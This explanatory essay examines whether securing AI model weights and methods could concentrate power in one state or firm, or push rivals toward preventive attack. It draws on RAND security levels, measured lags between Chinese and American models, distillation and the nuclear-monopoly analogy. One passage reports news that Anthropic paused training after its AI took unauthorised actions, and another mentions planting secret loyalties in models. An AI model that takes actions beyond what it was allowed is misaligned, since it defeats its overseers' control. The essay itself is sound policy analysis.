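# Whether security work on AI could concentrate power or provoke attacks between states

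## What is security work on AI, and what harm might it do?

AI security protects AI systems and the knowledge behind them from theft, tampering, destruction and misuse. It draws on ordinary computer security, counter-espionage and the physical protection of buildings and power supplies. Interest in it has grown as frontier models, the most capable models of their time, have improved. A small number of companies build these models. Most people who write about AI policy want more security, but some also worry about its side effects. Well-guarded AI could leave one state, company or small group in sole control of a very powerful technology, or push a rival state to attack before falling too far behind. Nobody has measured either effect. The arguments that they could happen rest on reasoning, comparison with other technologies and a short record of events.

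### What a thief would take

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and they cost far more to produce than to use. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who copies the weights avoids the training cost and needs only some chips and the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal. They can then run the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

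Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how behind a model, such as the design of the network, a way to clean data, or a technique that makes a finished model cheaper to run. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). That is roughly a threefold gain each year (2^(12/8)). The computing power used in training runs also grew, by about fivefold a year, so effective computing power rose more than tenfold annually. A state with too few chips could make up part of its shortfall by stealing methods.

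Stolen weights give the thief one working model, while stolen insights help the thief build models, including later and better ones. Using those insights takes chips, data and engineers, so they mostly help rivals who are already strong. Weights are more useful to a criminal gang or a terrorist group. Some insights could still help a small team, such as cheap techniques for improving a finished model that is already public.

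Insights are also harder to guard than weights, which are very large files that a developer can keep on a few servers. An insight may be recorded in code and documents and known to dozens of people. Participants in RAND's workshop thought that even the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

### Four kinds of security work

The United States standards body NIST defines information security broadly enough to cover unauthorised disclosure, modification, disruption, destruction and use, as Ladish and Heim noted in *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022). For AI, that comes to four different jobs:

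- Keeping weights and insights secret, through encryption, staff vetting and limits on who can read what.
- Preventing tampering, so that nobody can secretly alter a model, its training data or the software around it. Comparing systems regularly against a trusted copy is one method.
- Hardening facilities, which means making them difficult to disable by protecting, burying, dispersing or duplicating them.
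- Restricting who may use a model, and for what, by checking customers, blocking dangerous requests or withholding the model from sale.

Discussions of AI security often group different kinds of work together. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one programme that both makes models harder to misuse and protects their weights from theft. A 2024 RAND report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and lists integrity, availability and the misuse of legitimate access as separate concerns.

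The four jobs are worth separating because they affect power in different ways. Secrecy slows down copying, while hardening only makes a facility difficult for a rival to knock out. Protection against tampering can work against a would-be monopolist because it makes it harder to plant a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group. Restrictions on use determine who outside the company benefits from a model. They also limit distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which requires no break-in. Some measures do several of these jobs. For example, cutting a network off from the outside world hinders both spies and saboteurs.

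### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, sorts attacking operations into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5) and matches each with a security level (SL1 to SL5). Each security level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Rough upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | One person, several days, $1,000 |
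| SL2 | Opportunistic efforts by professionals (OC2) | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

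SL1, the lowest security level, includes multifactor authentication, which means employees log in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone. SL5, the highest, requires the weights to be kept on a completely isolated network, except where the model is in production use, and requires rules that stop even approved staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

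In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. RAND defines SL5 cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority state operations. The experts disagreed most about the upper levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels therefore summarise expert judgement about which measures should work, and nobody has tested the highest ones against the attackers they describe. RAND also assumed that the thief would be foreign. A developer whose own government spies on domestic companies would find its systems much harder to protect, which matters when the concern is what governments might do with AI.

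Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scale to algorithmic insights in 2026, with levels ISL1 to ISL5 covering the same classes of attacker. They consulted 20 experts and catalogued 44 routes of attack. The experts worried most about people leaking insights, either because a spy had recruited them or because they talked too freely. The lower levels are ordinary good practice. ISL5 includes travel restrictions, a ban on remote work on the protected insights, living quarters on site and strict compartmentalisation, which divides knowledge so that few people hold all of it. A company can reasonably aim for different levels, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights. The RAND team does not say which insights deserve protection, and it calls the question of whether society gains or loses when broadly useful ones spread "highly contested".

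### Where the leading developers stand

The newest evidence on actual security comes from the *Financial Times*, which reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both below level 3. All three accounts rely on the *Financial Times* report, so they count as one observation.

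An earlier assessment, the newsletter essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), reached a similar conclusion. It put frontier companies broadly at SL3 in mid-2026 and credited Anthropic with a few SL4-type measures, such as letting only approved programs run on its machines. It also listed lapses at Anthropic, including one in April 2026, when an unauthorised group reached the company's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Harjas (2026) recounts in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China* that the security start-up Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking over two employee accounts.

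If these ratings are right, the leading American companies can probably keep out criminal syndicates but not a determined state. In that case, neither company has very strong security, and worries about its effects are about where current recommendations lead.

### The ordinary case for security

The case for going further is strong. Ladish and Heim made an early version of it in 2022, when Ladish worked on security at Anthropic and Heim worked on AI governance. They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks, could threaten human survival if its builders are careless. They thought states would probably see AGI as strategically important and try to steal it from developers or their suppliers. As a precedent, they cited Chinese hackers who targeted more than 100 American drone companies between 2011 and 2013. Better security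 would make it harder for incautious groups to obtain AGI, and would relieve some of the competitive pressure on everyone else.

Besides states, criminals could steal a model to use for fraud or extortion, and terrorists might seek its help with weapons. *Closing the AI Security Gap* warns of faster cyberattacks and new pandemics if malicious actors obtain the strongest models. AI companies evidently take espionage seriously. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes their recruitment of former intelligence staff. However, ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) notes that stronger security could cost the companies a great deal.

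There is also a geopolitical argument. Amodei (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief executive in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first. Harjas adds that a lead is useful because it lets the leader slow down to make its systems safe, and that a single theft could wipe out the lead.

### The worry in two arguments

Harjas's reasoning contains the premise from which the opposite worry starts, namely that security preserves a lead. The monopoly argument runs as follows:

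1. One state or company leads in AI, and its rivals stay close partly by copying it.
2. Strong secrecy makes copying slow or impossible.
3. The leader stays ahead for longer, and its lead may widen if its AI speeds up its own research.
4. A large enough lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, one that no rival or coalition could resist.
5. Strong security can therefore help one party to a monopoly of power.

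The attack argument shares the premise about copying but ends elsewhere:

1. A state that trails in AI expects the leader to become able to dominate it.
2. The leader cannot credibly promise restraint, because nothing would hold it to the promise once it was stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.
3. Secrecy takes away the trailing state's chance of catching up by theft, and hardening will in time take away its chance of disabling the leader's facilities.
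4. The trailing state has more reason to strike while a strike can still work.
5. Strong security, or the prospect of it, can therefore help to bring on an attack.

Neither conclusion follows from security alone. The monopoly argument depends on its claim about copying. If rivals keep up mainly through published research, distillation or their own discoveries, securing the weights changes little. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some innovations confer an advantage for only weeks, while others may stay valuable for years, and the monopoly argument requires many of the longer-lasting ones. The attack argument depends more on what states believe. Ladish and Heim remark that espionage depends on whether a state perceives AI as strategically valuable, even if it is wrong, and the same presumably holds for a decision to attack.

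Part of the disagreement is about whether to trust the leader, rather than about the effects of security work. Someone who trusts the leader to use a long lead well can accept the first three steps of the monopoly argument and still want the strongest security available.

### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes an enemy attack is imminent, for example by bombing a data centre that it believes is about to be used for a crippling cyberattack. It attacks preventively when it expects its rival to be stronger later and would rather fight now, for example by bombing a data centre to stop the training of a model that might, in a few years, let its owner dominate everyone else.

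Most of what people call pre-emption in the debate about AI is preventive in this sense. Fast progress could mean that a rival becomes stronger in months rather than years, but a strike would still be preventive if the state launching it feared the rival's future strength rather than an imminent attack. The difference affects what evidence could justify or discourage a strike. A state that fears an imminent attack can look for preparations, such as troops massing at a border, but a state considering preventive war has to rely on a forecast, and forecasts about AI vary widely even among specialists.

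### Whose power, over whom

"Concentration of power" can also mean several things. Control over AI and its capabilities might shift to fewer states, fewer organisations or fewer people inside one organisation, and each of these can happen without the others. The United States might pull ahead of China while several American companies still compete strongly with one another. One company might outgrow the rest while its board, staff and regulators keep firm control over its management. Or the companies might stay evenly matched while a few executives in one of them gain private control of its best models.

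A single security measure can make some concentrations of power more likely and others less likely. Suppose a company requires two people to approve any access to its weights. This makes theft harder for foreign spies and rival firms, which may protect the company's lead, but it also makes it harder for a lone executive to take the model for private ends. Anthropic's 2026 policy appears to address both theft by outsiders and misuse by insiders. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), the policy recommends that the industry guard against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and it names RAND's SL4.

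## Does preventing theft give the leading state a monopoly?

The monopoly argument, as applied to states, depends on four premises: theft is a main way for the trailing state to catch up, security can stop theft, no other way of catching up is good enough, and the leader can turn the lead it keeps into lasting power. Most people who discuss the argument have in mind the United States as the leader and China as the trailing state.

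### The effective lead

A trailing state can match a leader's model in at least three ways. It can rediscover the methods through its own research, train a model on the leader's outputs (distillation), or steal the weights. A state that wants to catch up soon will take the quickest route, so the leader's effective lead is the shortest of the three times:

effective lead = min(rediscovery time, distillation time, theft time)

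Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival could match the leader's model in 9 months by rediscovery, 5 by distillation or 2 by theft. The effective lead is then 2 months. If the leader makes theft impossible, the lead grows only to 5 months, because the rival turns to distillation. It reaches 9 only if the leader stops distillation too. Stopping distillation alone adds nothing, since the rival can still catch up in 2 months by stealing the model.

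Security seldom works perfectly, but it can still delay a theft or make one less likely. In this example, delaying a theft from 2 months to 4 adds 2 months to the lead, but delaying it beyond 5 months adds nothing more. Cutting the chance of a successful theft from 80 to 20 per cent raises the average lead from 2.6 months (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5) to 4.4 (0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 5).

The formula treats the routes as separate, but a rival can combine them. For example, stolen training methods might speed up distillation, in which case protecting the methods would lengthen the lead even if nobody stole the weights.

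### A stolen model still needs chips

A thief who copies a model still needs computers to run it. Suppose the leader can run a million copies of its best model and the thief, with a tenth as much computing power, can run 100,000. If the thief's stock of chips doubles every six months (again an invented figure), it needs about 20 months, or 3.3 doublings, to run as many copies as the leader runs today. For work that takes huge numbers of copies, such as automating AI research, the leader is therefore about 20 months ahead whether or not anyone steals the model. For work that a few copies can do, such as breaking into a particular network, the lead is still the 2 or 5 months of the earlier example.

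A tenfold gap in computing power is realistic. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a newsletter essay from the American research group Epoch AI. The United States announced further limits on China's access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). Chips therefore give the United States some protection that does not depend on keeping secrets.

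That protection may not last. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for strict secrecy in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks China may be able to outbuild the United States in data centres and power supply, so a stolen model might let China win the race to superintelligence even if it only drew China level at first. If he is right, preventing theft will matter more as the gap in chips narrows.

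### How far behind the followers are

The measured gap between American and Chinese models is a rough test of the premise that no route other than theft is good enough. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. Other evaluators compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which customers can use only through the developer. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap.

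Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The British government's AI Security Institute estimates how far open models lag in hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as does Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

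| Comparison | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| Open and closed models, general index, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Open and closed models, nine public tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
| Open and closed models, eight private tests | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
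| Open and closed models, hacking, July 2026 | AISI | 4–7 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking, October 2026 | Barry | 6–7 months |

The private tests suggest a lag nearly twice as long as the public ones do, and they are probably the better guide to general ability, since developers can tune a model to tests they have seen. In hacking, the gap narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025. The gap has stayed roughly the same since July, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares a Chinese model from October with an American one from June.

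The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, is more alarmed. It warns that China's models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. As evidence, it cites an American developer's finding that a new Zhipu model could build complete attacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had five months earlier. Five months is within the range that AISI had already measured, so the finding is worrying more because of the damage a model at that level could do than because of any sudden narrowing of the gap.

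The effective lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present level. Evaluators instead measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, so none of the figures above is quite the effective lead. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01, draws this distinction between forward-looking and backward-looking gaps. Epoch's average backward-looking gap of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index, and a follower that gains only 1 point a month would need eight months to cover them.

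The lag also depends on when new methods appear. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes open models closing most of a gap before a new generation of closed models pulls away. Meta's open Llama 3.1 overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, but OpenAI had already released GPT-4o. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o that December, seven months after GPT-4o's release.

If these followers have not been using stolen weights, the measurements show that they can stay some four to ten months behind without them. Making theft impossible would then remove the danger that a theft suddenly shortens the American lead, but it would not by itself lengthen that lead.

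All these comparisons use models that evaluators can access. Companies sometimes hold back their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so the true lead can be larger than the measured one. Theft makes more difference when the leader withholds more, because a thief could take an unreleased model, whereas a rival that relies on distillation has to wait until it can query the model.

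### How much distillation explains

American officials believe that distillation is how Chinese developers keep up. The fullest public accusation is a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September 2026. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens of output from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe a grey market of resellers, called "transfer stations", that hide where requests come from. They judge that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy.

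The agencies infer this central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much effort the companies put in, but not how much worse their models would have been without the campaigns. The advisory's dates also conflict with its list of sources. It dates DeepSeek's collection of data for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. The original R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used the two models for later versions of V3, but that would have been after the period the advisory gives.

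People disagree about how much distillation has narrowed the gap. An American official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique. Reuters also reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that distillation is common in industry and often modest in scale. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. The researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

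Epoch AI has made the most useful attempt to estimate the size of the effect, asking whether a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could make up the difference. Distillation might let such a developer get close to the leader's broad abilities with several times less computing power, which helps a great deal but probably does not cover a tenfold gap. Epoch AI describes its evidence as patchy, and part of it comes from DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1 into smaller models. R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Distillation transfers reasoning skills incompletely, because models usually acquire them through large amounts of their own trial and error.

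Weaker developers can also narrow the gap by rediscovering methods themselves. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, with little public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, sometimes using several times less computing power. Once one developer succeeds, the others know that the approach works and is worth their effort. But Epoch AI doubts that copying ideas favours weaker developers enough to overcome a tenfold gap. It points out that the leaders copy ideas as well, and that a new training run may take three months even when the developer knows what to do.

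In the invented example, the leader can increase the 5-month figure for distillation. American companies can detect suspicious customers, alter the answers they give them, or keep their best models off the market. If they do this and also prevent theft, the lead moves towards the 9 months of rediscovery. The combination could plausibly lengthen the American lead, while protecting the weights alone probably would not. But Brundage, who used to advise OpenAI on policy, notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that defending against distillation without making a product less useful seems hard. He also thinks people sometimes overstate the effect of distillation. Even if R1 drew on o1, it was weaker than OpenAI's best models.

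### What thieves have taken, and what security can stop

No state has been publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a frontier model. The September advisory is about outputs that companies collected by querying models. The best-known criminal case involves know-how. American prosecutors announced in early 2024 that a Chinese national had been arrested for stealing AI code from Google.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Intelligence services hide their successes, and victims may not notice or may keep quiet. *Situational Awareness* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed that China was downloading all American AI research every night. Publicly released Chinese models lag behind American ones, which is some evidence that Chinese companies have not been building on current American weights, since with those weights they could have released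 better models sooner. The lag doesn't show whether a government is using a stolen model in secret.

Aschenbrenner did not think the theft of weights mattered much in 2024, because stealing GPT-4 without the methods behind it would have done little for China. He feared the theft of a later model that could do AI research on its own, which would let the thief start improving AI as fast as the leader. On that view, the first premise of the monopoly argument is a forecast. No one has shown that theft has been a main route for catching up, but it could become one when a single model is enough to produce its successors.

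Brundage thinks developers can protect weights from theft, but probably not most of their algorithmic insights. Almost nobody needs direct access to the weights, even inside the company, so engineers can limit how much data leaves the building while still letting customers use the model.

*Situational Awareness* is more hopeful about keeping insights secret. Perhaps only dozens of people need to know in detail how a breakthrough works, and a company could vet and monitor them closely. Trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. Aschenbrenner estimated that protecting its methods could give the United States an advantage equal to 10 to 100 times more computing power, and he expected American companies to be years ahead if they kept their secrets.

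Since then the followers have stayed within months of the leader. Aschenbrenner could attribute this to leaks, which he predicted. Someone who doubts the value of secrecy could say that Chinese researchers found the same methods themselves. Both explanations fit the lag, so we can't tell from it how much longer the lead would have been with good security. The quick imitation of o1 suggests that at least some major methods are easy to rediscover once people know they exist.

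### The American nuclear monopoly

The clearest historical comparison is with the atomic bomb. The United States tested the first one in July 1945 and remained the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Soviet spies had obtained detailed information about the American design, above all from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos. The first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of the American plutonium bomb.

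Estimates of how much time Soviet spies saved are fairly modest. In 1951, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy put the gain at 18 months or more. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judged that the Soviet Union could have had a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. Perfect secrecy might therefore have extended the four-year American monopoly to six or seven years. Both estimates are counterfactual, but they agree that espionage shortened the monopoly and that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb without it.

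The Soviet programme also needed uranium, as an AI programme needs chips. The country had little of it in 1945, and even with stolen designs it had to find, mine and process more. Some of the most valuable information was also public from August 1945. Hiroshima showed that a bomb was possible, and within days the American government published the Smyth Report, a general account of its project.

Stealing model weights could save a rival a larger share of development time than stealing the atomic bomb design saved the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union still had to build factories and a bomb, so the stolen design was more like an algorithmic insight than like model weights, which a thief with enough chips could start using almost at once. But AI companies sell the public access to their models, so a rival that fails to steal the weights could fall back on distillation, which means training its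 own model on another model's outputs. The Soviet Union had no similar alternative, because American bomb-makers did not sell the use of their product.

The nuclear case also shows that a lead does not always become lasting power. The United States had no nuclear rival for four years, but this did not give it control over the Soviet Union, which blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before it had a bomb of its own. This was partly because the American arsenal was small at first, with about nine weapons at the end of 1946 and 50 two years later, and Soviet armies stood in the middle of Europe. It was also partly because of American leaders' choices. Some Americans called for a preventive war, but no president began one.

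AI could turn out differently from the bomb if it speeds up its own development. A system that automates AI research might turn a lead of a few months into a much larger gap in ability. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* holds that even months of lead on superintelligence could give a decisive military advantage. That conclusion rests on reasoning about systems that did not yet exist, and no evidence so far tests it directly. Without such a speed-up, the lead of four to ten months that evaluators have measured seems unlikely to give lasting control over a large, nuclear-armed state.

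The state with the best AI may still face rivals whose AI is good enough to hurt it. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, argues that the United States should judge Chinese AI by what it can do, not by how far behind it is. A system that can run a cyber campaign on its own is dangerous even if an American system is better. Remler means this as a warning about China, but it also weakens the argument that preventing theft gives the leading state a monopoly.

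### Would secure weights speed up the race?

Even if security does not create a monopoly, the prospect of one could make states compete harder. *Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues this by comparing two extremes. If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, and few would pay for it. If nobody could steal a model, the first country or company to build AGI could dominate everyone else, and the incentive to invest and race would be enormous. Each step towards better security therefore makes racing more attractive, because winning is worth more and losing is worse when the loser cannot copy the winner's model.

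*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, comes to the opposite conclusion. It argues that the United States has to discount its lead if China might steal the weights. Better security increases the effective lead, which gives the leader less need to hurry and more time to make its systems safe. Forethought says this "probably" reduces racing, though it describes the paper as a rough research note. *Situational Awareness* makes the same argument more strongly, saying that a lead of one or two years leaves a reasonable margin for safety, while one or two months means a breakneck arms race.

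The two sides are discussing different parts of the same decision. A state's incentive to make an extra effort is roughly the stake (the difference between winning and losing) multiplied by how much the effort improves its chance of winning. Suppose that for each month only one state has AGI, that state gains 10 points and the other loses 10. The stake is then 20 points per month of effective lead, or 40 points for a 2-month lead and 100 for a 5-month lead.

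In a close race, an extra effort that raises the leader's chance of winning by 20 percentage points is worth 8 points (0.2 × 40). If secure weights put the leader so far ahead that the same effort adds only 5 percentage points, it is worth 5 points (0.05 × 100), and the leader can slow down, as Forethought expects. If the effort still adds 10 percentage points, it is worth 10 points (0.1 × 100), and the leader races harder, as the forum post predicts. These numbers are also invented, and nobody has estimated the real ones.

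The forum argument depends on states and investors anticipating a theft and caring a great deal about being the only one with AGI. Forethought's argument depends on the leader having a lead, knowing roughly how large it is, and using it for caution. A government that has justified its AI programme by the need to beat China might find it hard to pause even when it is well ahead, a difficulty Forethought raises about merging Western projects. Competition at home is another obstacle. Brundage observed that no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a company with a comfortable lead over China could still feel pressed by a domestic rival.

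Security could let the leading state slow down by increasing its lead, but a larger lead does not calm the trailing state in the same way. If the trailing state had been relying on theft as a cheap way to catch up, losing that option gives it more reason to spend on its own research and chips, unless it is so far behind that it gives up. It might also consider attacking the leader's facilities. If it speeds up its own work, the leader might speed up again in response.

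Investment so far does not fit the forum argument well, as its author admits. If the risk of theft discouraged investment, few people should have wanted to fund AGI while security was weak, yet OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single funding round. Investors may expect to earn their money back before anyone steals the product, or may think a thief would not have enough chips to serve the same customers. They may also give theft little thought. Weak security has not held investment back much, so stronger security may not increase it much.

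## Does security leave fewer organisations able to build or use advanced AI?

Preventing theft may reduce the number of organisations inside the leading country that can build or use the best models, even if it does little to help one country pull ahead of another. Smaller developers might not be able to afford high security. A government might merge rival projects into one that is easier to guard. Developers might also keep their best models for a few chosen customers, although so far they have done that mainly to prevent misuse, not theft.

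### What high security costs

Nobody has published a full price for the highest security levels. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, comes closest in its proposal for a national push towards SL5, where it estimates that full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. That estimate doesn't separate the extra cost of security from the cost of the buildings and chips that any large AI data centre needs.

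Lost time may matter more than money. The newsletter AI Lab Watch argues that SL5 would be a heavy burden mainly because it would slow development, though its author is passing on impressions from conversations with security specialists. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from the leading AI companies, has produced a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which gives an idea of where the delay would come from.

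The draft would keep the weights of a company's most valuable models in "enclaves" inside the isolated network that SL5 requires. Each enclave sits in a single building and runs only software that staff have tested and signed. Anyone moving a large amount of data out has to carry it on encrypted disks or similar media, which may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. The draft also calls for chips with security features that take years to develop, so a developer has to persuade chip-makers early, which would presumably be harder for a small customer than a large one.

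The rules for staff would be expensive too. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) warned that dividing up knowledge as strictly as secret government programmes do would carry "prohibitive productivity costs". She added that American security clearances take too long for the industry, that many of its technical staff are not US citizens, and that few top engineers want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, points out that containing an intruder can mean stopping the machines, which loses an AI company a lot of valuable computing time.

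These costs rise steeply towards the top of the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that an ordinary company could probably manage the first three levels of security for algorithmic insights, but that the fourth and fifth might be impossible without government help.

Anthropic's recent experience gives some idea of how much time and staff security work can take. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in which its AI took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) adds that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams, while product teams stopped developing new features. In November the company began moving more than 100 further employees from the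 teams that build its models to work on alignment, monitoring and safeguards as well as security, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Not all of this effort was aimed at preventing theft, but a developer with 100 employees could not reassign staff on this scale.

A fixed security cost takes a larger share of a small developer's budget. In an invented example, a security programme that costs $200 million a year would take 2 per cent of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, and 40 per cent of the budget of one that spends $500 million.

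Strict security can also slow research. If it slows every company by a fifth, their relative positions stay the same, but a company that adopts it alone falls behind. IFP and AI Lab Watch expect this to discourage companies from going first. AI Lab Watch adds that a company can't easily prove its security level to competitors, so each has reason to suspect the others of cutting corners. A rule binding every company would remove the disadvantage of going first, but smaller developers would still bear the fixed cost.

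### Small developers and open weights

Lawmakers have so far mostly spared small developers by attaching duties to large models or large companies. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) describes the general approach of basing requirements on a model's development cost or the computing power used to develop it. Its examples include a January 2025 US rule that restricted exports of the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The US government dropped that rule a few months later.

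The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53, from 2025, requires developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year to publish an account of how they protect unreleased weights. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring developers of the largest models to protect their weights, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

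None of these laws requires security close to SL5. A start-up that adapts someone else's model, or trains a small one of its own, will usually fall below the laws' thresholds. It also has less that a foreign intelligence service would want to steal.

Open-weight developers cannot meet a requirement to keep a model's weights secret, because they publish them. SB 53 avoids this conflict by covering only unreleased weights. A law that required SL4 or SL5 for every model above some level of ability would end open release at that level, however much money the developer had. Companies that build products on open models would then have to buy access from a closed developer or use a weaker model.

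How much organisations would lose from a ban on releasing model weights depends on whether they can afford to run the models. *Why the security monopoly model doesn't work for AI*, an essay by Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, argues that open weights shift little power while a few large firms own the computing infrastructure. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a case in which training costs stop growing but the computing power needed to use a model rises a hundredfold. Free weights would then save users only a small part of the total bill, so they would be worth less to start-ups and thieves. Banning the release of such a model would stop few users from running it at scale, because few could afford to, but banning the release of a capable model that is cheap to run would affect many more.

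### One Western project

Companies that cannot afford SL5 facilities alone could share them. IFP proposes that the American government own the secure data centres and operate them through partnerships with industry, much as it does with its national laboratories. This could spare smaller developers the cost, but it would also let the government decide who gets access.

A government could go further and merge the separate projects. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined this in a 2024 Forethought paper on whether there should be a single Western AGI project. One project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would also have more money than any of several smaller projects, and probably better access to the government's security expertise.

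Those advantages might not make theft less likely. A project that held all the best Western AI would be a more valuable target, so attackers would try harder and might start before its defences were ready. A very large project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate ones combined. The government could instead provide or require strong security for several projects without merging them. Hadshar and Davidson think a single project's weights would be harder to steal but attackers would be more motivated, and they can't tell which effect is larger. They expect centralisation to protect better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the means to respond with a bigger effort.

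They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. No competing Western project would remain with the expertise to notice wrongdoing and an incentive to expose it. The single project would have less need to sell its best systems, so everyone else would probably get worse AI. It would also work more closely with the government, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to five. The project and the government would then be less able to check each other. All this would make it easier for people inside the project to seize power.

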